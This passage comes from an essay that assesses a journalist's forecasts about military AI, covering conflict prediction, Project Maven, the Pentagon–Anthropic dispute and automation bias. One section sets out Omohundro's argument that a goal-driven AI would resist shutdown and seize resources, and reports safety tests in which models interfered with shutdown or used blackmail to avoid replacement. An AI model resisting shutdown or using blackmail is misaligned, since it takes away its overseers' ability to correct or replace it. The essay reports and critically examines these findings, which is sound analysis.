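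The programme did reasonably well on cancer. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, designed the tests, and *Final Report on MITRE Evaluations for the DARPA Big Mechanism Program* (2022) describes them. In the first phase, systems had a week to process 1,000 papers. In the last phase, MITRE gave them twenty published results on how drugs affected cancer cells, and the two best systems offered plausible explanations for seventeen and nineteen of them. Both drew on expert knowledge and human-edited databases as well as their own reading. MITRE designed this test to assess explanation rather than prediction. DARPA later tried related methods on food shortages in a programme called World Modelers, but no public evidence suggests that either programme produced a system that a general could use to decide where to send troops.

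Tucker's article also covered Open Source Indicators, a programme run by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. Its teams tried to predict unrest from news, blogs and social media without needing to understand its causes. Tucker reported that Naren Ramakrishnan of Virginia Tech had "effectively predicted" Mexico's Yo Soy 132 student movement in 2012. However, Ramakrishnan's team dates its live forecasts from November 2012, six months after the movement began, so any live forecast must have been of a later protest. MITRE scored the system's live forecasts for ten Latin American countries, and its warnings came more than a week ahead on average. Tucker acknowledged the method's limits, noting that another success, locating Osama bin Laden from news reports, was retroactive, and that such indicators had missed the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

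Protests are frequent, which makes them easier to forecast. Civil wars are rare. Since 1945, one has begun in fewer than two of every hundred country-years (one country observed for one year). A model that always predicts peace is therefore right more than 98 per cent of the time, but it is useless because it misses every war. Models should instead be judged by how many outbreaks they predict and how many false alarms they raise.

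In 2016, David Muchlinski and colleagues seemed to have made a breakthrough in predicting civil war. Their machine-learning model predicted nine of twenty outbreaks in data held back for testing, while older statistical models predicted none. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton re-examined this and other studies in 2023. Of twelve papers on predicting civil war, four claimed that complex machine learning beat the older models, but all four had given their models information that would not have been available for a real forecast. With the errors corrected, the complex models were not meaningfully better.

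Samuel Bazzi and colleagues (2022) tested prediction under better conditions, using two decades of unusually detailed local records from Colombia and Indonesia. Their models reliably found the places where violence persisted, which a commander usually knows already, but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations a year ahead. Forecasters do have plenty of cases to learn from, since Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) counts more active conflicts involving states than at any time since the Second World War.

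In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, the head of US Northern Command, said that AI gave "days of advanced warning", a capability that sounded like Tucker's machine. His command had just finished the third Global Information Dominance Experiment, which the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) dates to 8–15 July. In the scenario, a rival such as China or Russia threatened a supply route like the Panama Canal. Defense One's *AI Gives 'Days of Advanced' Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reported that AI had in some instances cut a commander's decision cycle from days to minutes.

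The software gave warning by detecting preparations. It learned what was normal at a site, such as the usual number of cars in a car park, and raised an alert when that changed. In The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence*, VanHerck says that an analyst might never have looked at a particular satellite image in the past, but that images were now examined within minutes. This is valuable, but it only works once the other side has started to move. VanHerck was also a commander describing his own exercise, and he gave no figure for false alarms.

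Spotting preparations has worked in a crisis. In late 2021 American officials saw Russian forces massing around Ukraine and began warning of an invasion. In early February 2022, three weeks before the attack, the Pentagon ordered about 3,000 troops to Poland, Germany and Romania. This was much as Tucker had hoped, but the officials relied on satellite pictures and secret intelligence about Russian plans rather than a causal model of why wars begin.

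The machine described in the 2015 article has not appeared, but the forecast is too vague to judge because it gives no date and is qualified with "if" and "perhaps".

### Networked forces

William Roper, who ran the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, made a much more definite forecast in March 2017. He said that on the first or second day of battle, American aircraft would go out to "collect data, do data reconnaissance" rather than to destroy enemy aircraft or other systems, so that the American learning system became smarter than the enemy's. Tucker, who reported this in Government Executive's *The Next Big War Will Turn on AI, Says U.S. Secret-Weapons Czar*, added that the hope was to crush the enemy on the third day.

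Roper's forecast about the next major war failed, because the attackers in Ukraine and Iran did not wait a day or two to collect data before striking. Russia opened its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 with missile and air strikes. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Wired-Gov's *Clear Warning* (2026) calls it the first major war between states in which both sides used drones and loitering munitions (one-way drones that circle until they find a target) from the start of hostilities.

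In the remarks Tucker quotes, he did not limit his forecast to a war against an equal, with a learning system on each side, though he may have meant to. The attackers had collected data on their targets before the first day, but that doesn't support his forecast, because air forces did the same long before AI.

Roper was right about the value of the data. He complained that the Pentagon used data in a fight and then forgot it, whereas technology companies kept it to train their systems. Ukraine kept its data too, though it collected it during the fighting rather than beforehand. By the end of 2024 one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had gathered about two million hours of drone video, which developers could use to train AI to recognise targets and judge tactics.

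**Project Maven.** The Pentagon began its own attempt, Project Maven, in April 2017, a month after Roper spoke. At first it only had to find objects such as vehicles in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. It later grew into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. The system puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match each target with a weapon. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an Army corps using the system in exercises had matched the output of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In February 2024, American forces used Maven to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

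In the 2026 war with Iran, AI helped plan operations that struck more than 13,000 targets. The military now relies on such tools at that scale, but the total doesn't measure how many of the strikes would have happened without AI, or how many hit what the planners thought they were hitting.

Tucker also made a forecast of his own that came true. In September 2017, he wrote in Defense One's *The Future the US Military is Constructing* that artificial intelligence would play "an important supporting role" in helping commanders make sense of all their linked devices and weapons.

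The article mainly covered a plan to connect every weapon, vehicle and device in a single web. Tucker wrote that leaders of all the services were converging on this plan, and he compared the result to a giant nervous system. General David Goldfein of the Air Force wanted aircraft to share data as Tesla's cars do, so that once one met electronic jamming, the others would avoid it. Admiral John Richardson of the Navy said, "I want to network everything to everything." Such a link had already worked in 2016, when a Marine Corps F-35B sent targeting data to a system used on Navy destroyers and that system shot down a target drone with a missile.

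The Pentagon turned the idea into a formal effort called Joint All-Domain Command and Control. But the services pursued it separately, the Army through Project Convergence, the Navy through Project Overmatch and the Air Force through its Advanced Battle Management System. In 2023 the Pentagon's AI office revived the experiments that Northern Command had started, and in February 2024 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a first, minimal version of the joint system was ready. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no overall framework to guide its investments or measure its progress.

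Tucker wrote that the military was moving in this direction "with both determination and speed", which is partly true. He was right about the direction, and Maven now gives several commands a shared picture of the battlefield. His claim about speed is harder to accept, because after eight years the auditors could find no agreed way to measure progress, and nobody has connected every weapon to every other.

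He also predicted that the push, which had attracted little concern from the public or Congress, would attract more. Within months, thousands of Google employees had signed a letter opposing the company's work on Maven, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. In 2026 the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models drew attention to the subject again. This forecast also came true, although people objected to what AI might do in war and hardly at all to the network Tucker was writing about.

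## Commercial AI in the Pentagon and Tucker's warnings

Tucker has also warned about AI itself, first in *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising* (April 2014), published a month before the article on armed drones. In it he presented the work of Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who thought "anti-social" AI was likely unless designers changed their methods.

### The chess robot

Omohundro's argument starts with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how well it serves the system's goal. A rational system chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In simplified form:

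*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a possible outcome, *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* if the system takes action *a*, and *U*(*s*) is the utility of *s*.

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess. Suppose it values each win at 1 and expects 1,000 more wins if it stays switched on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it. Doing nothing then has an expected utility of 500. If guarding the plug means ten fewer wins but makes the robot safe, guarding has a utility of 990, so the robot does it. It resists because an unplugged robot wins no games, not because anyone gave it a wish to survive. If it expects the owner to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the owner permanently. More computing power and copies of itself would also help it win. He concludes that rational systems tend to protect themselves,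 acquire resources, replicate and become more efficient.

Tucker explains the formula as a feedback loop in which a program repeats whatever has served its goal. That describes a rat learning to press a lever better than it describes Omohundro's robot, which plans ahead and so could resist being unplugged the first time anyone tried.

The headline leaves out a condition that the argument depends on, though Tucker includes it in the article. Omohundro wrote that such systems would probably cause harm "unless they are very carefully designed", and he recommended building AI slowly and in layers, much as ancient builders supported an arch with scaffolding until it could stand. Tucker ends the article with his own forecast that, without better safeguards, people will have "an increasingly difficult time" turning these systems off.

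Safety tests have since given the argument some support. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research found that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that models from several companies sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Both results came from artificial situations. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 added that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

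These findings support the claim about self-protection better than the one about gathering resources. They also don't show that the models reason like the chess robot. A language model learns from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and it may be imitating those stories. The headline is too vague to judge because it gives no date and Tucker doesn't define an uprising. His own sentence gives no date either, though it looks more reasonable now than it did in 2014.

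### The Pentagon's language models

By July 2025 the Pentagon was buying general-purpose AI from the companies that sell it to the public. That month it gave contracts worth $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. In December Google agreed to put its Gemini models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, which has 3 million approved users, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

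In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy, led by seven projects, to speed up its use of AI. Nextgov lists Tucker's article under the headline "Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy", referring to xAI's model Grok. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

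Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that these categories had a lot of grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate use by use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, worried that a model might stop working in the middle of a mission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the technology could not handle some uses safely. He also pointed out that the Pentagon contradicted itself by threatening both to ban Claude as a security risk and to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply it as essential.

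On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind the government's actions "slim". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the military free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic by cutting it off from unrelated business. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law.

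On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and by 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Three expectations

In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after staff protests over Project Maven. The subheading of Defense One's *What Google's return to defense AI means* (2025) contains a forecast that "only the Pentagon will set boundaries". This can be scored by checking whether anyone else has set a limit that the Pentagon had to respect. In the article itself, Tucker writes that the Pentagon "must act as the primary regulator" of AI in combat, which is an opinion about who should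 be in charge and can't be scored as a forecast.

Anthropic had set two limits on the use of Claude, which until February 2026 was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon then banned the model rather than accept them. OpenAI signed a deal for classified work within hours of the ban. Scientific American reported that it added limits on surveillance after staff and the public protested. Google signed its own classified deal in April. Both companies say they oppose the same two uses as Anthropic, but critics quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) say the contract language behind these promises is not legally binding. Congress had set no limits on autonomous weapons when the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began.

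The forecast is partly true. Companies can still write limits into their contracts, but the Pentagon has shown that it will replace a supplier that refuses to lift those limits.

The headline of Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) is much bolder than what its source said. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, told Tucker that "maybe there is a smaller-parameter model that could run on a laptop". (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and a model with fewer of them needs less computing power.) Tadross was thinking of a war with China, where jamming might cut a unit off from distant data centres, so it would need a model it could carry.

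The article also conflates smaller data sets with smaller models. Sasha Baker of OpenAI described tools built on smaller, specialised data sets for the national laboratories, but a model trained or adapted on a small data set can still be very large.

Since then the Pentagon's best-known purchases have been large models. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Michael explained that he wants several of them so that the military isn't stuck with one that has fallen behind. That doesn't rule out small models for units in the field. Defense One (2024) had already described the Pentagon as pursuing both kinds at once, which was a better forecast than the later headline. The headline is too vague to judge, since it gives no date and no measure of what "the future" would look like, but so far events have gone against it.

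**Replacing Claude.** The third forecast is the easiest to check. On 26 February 2026, the day before the ban, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the dispute, who thought it could take three months or longer, and possibly twelve or more, before the military again had such a powerful tool on its classified networks. Staff would have to reroute the data they fed into the model, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies that used Claude, and check that the replacement worked as expected.

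In March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said just starting the move would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. On 10 September Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. That was just over seven months after the ban and about a month after the 180-day deadline.

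This reported forecast came true, although the estimates of a year or more were too high. The sources were estimating when an equally powerful model would be available, not when the last copy of Claude would be removed. The Pentagon has not published the date such a model became available, but Michael's "months ago" fits an estimate of three months or a little more. Another official in Tucker's article expected more leading models on GenAI.mil before the summer. That seems to have been optimistic, since Vincent wrote in September that ChatGPT and Grok had only recently arrived there.

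Michael also told reporters that Maven's users liked the new ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and gave no measurements, so his statement is weak evidence that the replacement is better.

### Human judgement

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Tucker warned in Defense One that commercial AI tools "might weaken" the military's ability to tell fact from fiction. In the article, *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, he argued that the dispute over autonomous weapons was hiding this deeper danger. A former senior military official told him that commanders run out of prepared targets after about two weeks of war and then demand more. At that point, a tool that produces targets quickly is most tempting and staff have the least time to check its work.

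Tucker relies mainly on three pieces of research. For the first, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, when the chatbot was right, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot, and when it was wrong, accuracy was 15 points lower. Tucker writes that users relied on the AI "even when they know it's wrong", but the experiments don't show that. People who used the chatbot became more confident even when it misled them, which suggests that many hadn't noticed its errors.

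For the second, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton asked 557 people to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. In the classic version of this task, someone who sees 2, 4, 6 might guess "even numbers that go up by two" when the rule is really "any increasing numbers". Seeing 8, 10, 12 will make them surer of the guess but no closer to the rule. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to agree with the user. People who saw examples drawn without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often.

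In the third, a review of earlier research, Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California and colleagues argue that language models make people write and reason more alike. Dehghani told Tucker that this could discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions.

Both experiments tested civilians on puzzles, so they can't show how a trained analyst would behave with a real target. Neither measured whether people's own abilities declined after months of using AI, which is the claim that opens Tucker's article. Better evidence for that claim comes from medicine. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopists found that after their clinics introduced AI, they detected growths in 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28 per cent before. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

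The military has trusted a machine too much before. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that operators had learned to trust the system's software. Patriot crews faced the same difficulty of overruling a machine with very little time to decide, although the system was not a language model.

The Pentagon has a good case for using these tools anyway. David Wiltse, the chief data officer of US European Command, told Tucker in 2025 that the command had gone from about three main data sources for its picture of the battlefield to 200 live ones in eight to ten months. For years, staff had prepared the daily summary of people, equipment and munitions almost entirely by hand, as a PowerPoint slide. One official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours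 on government systems. That is one person's estimate, but it explains why staff want the tools. The tools' mistakes should also be compared with those of a tired officer who has 200 sources to read.

Both sides can use the Wharton figures. If a chatbot adds 25 points when it is right and takes away 15 when it is wrong, users gain on average if it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. That threshold assumes that an extra error does as much harm as an extra correct answer does good. If an error does ten times as much harm, the chatbot has to be right about 86 per cent of the time. The lower figure may be close enough for a staff summary, but even the higher one is probably too low for a list of targets.

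Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how often the tools are right in military use. An Anthropic official told Tucker the company had not confirmed that Claude was reliable enough to compile target lists, and the company learned only afterwards that planners had used it for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. Tucker found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how the tools affected the people using them. His warning is too vague to judge as a forecast because he wrote "might" and gave no date, but it would be fairly easy to test.

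The Pentagon could give analysts past cases with known answers and randomly assign some of them to work with the AI, making sure it was wrong on some cases. If the AI users missed errors that unaided analysts caught, Tucker would be right about the immediate danger. To test for lasting damage, the Pentagon would need to take the tool away after several months and compare the groups again. Tucker would be wrong if the AI users caught errors just as often and kept their skills. Records of how often staff reject the AI's suggestions would also help, but only if someone checked whether they were rejecting the mistaken ones.

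Since 2014, Tucker has shifted his emphasis from machines that resist their owners to people who stop questioning what machines produce. The newer worry is in some tension with his hope in The Naked Future that prediction would make individuals more capable. He doesn't say that he has changed his mind, and the two warnings are compatible. Omohundro's argument depends on somebody noticing when a system needs to be unplugged, and people who have stopped checking its work are less likely to notice.
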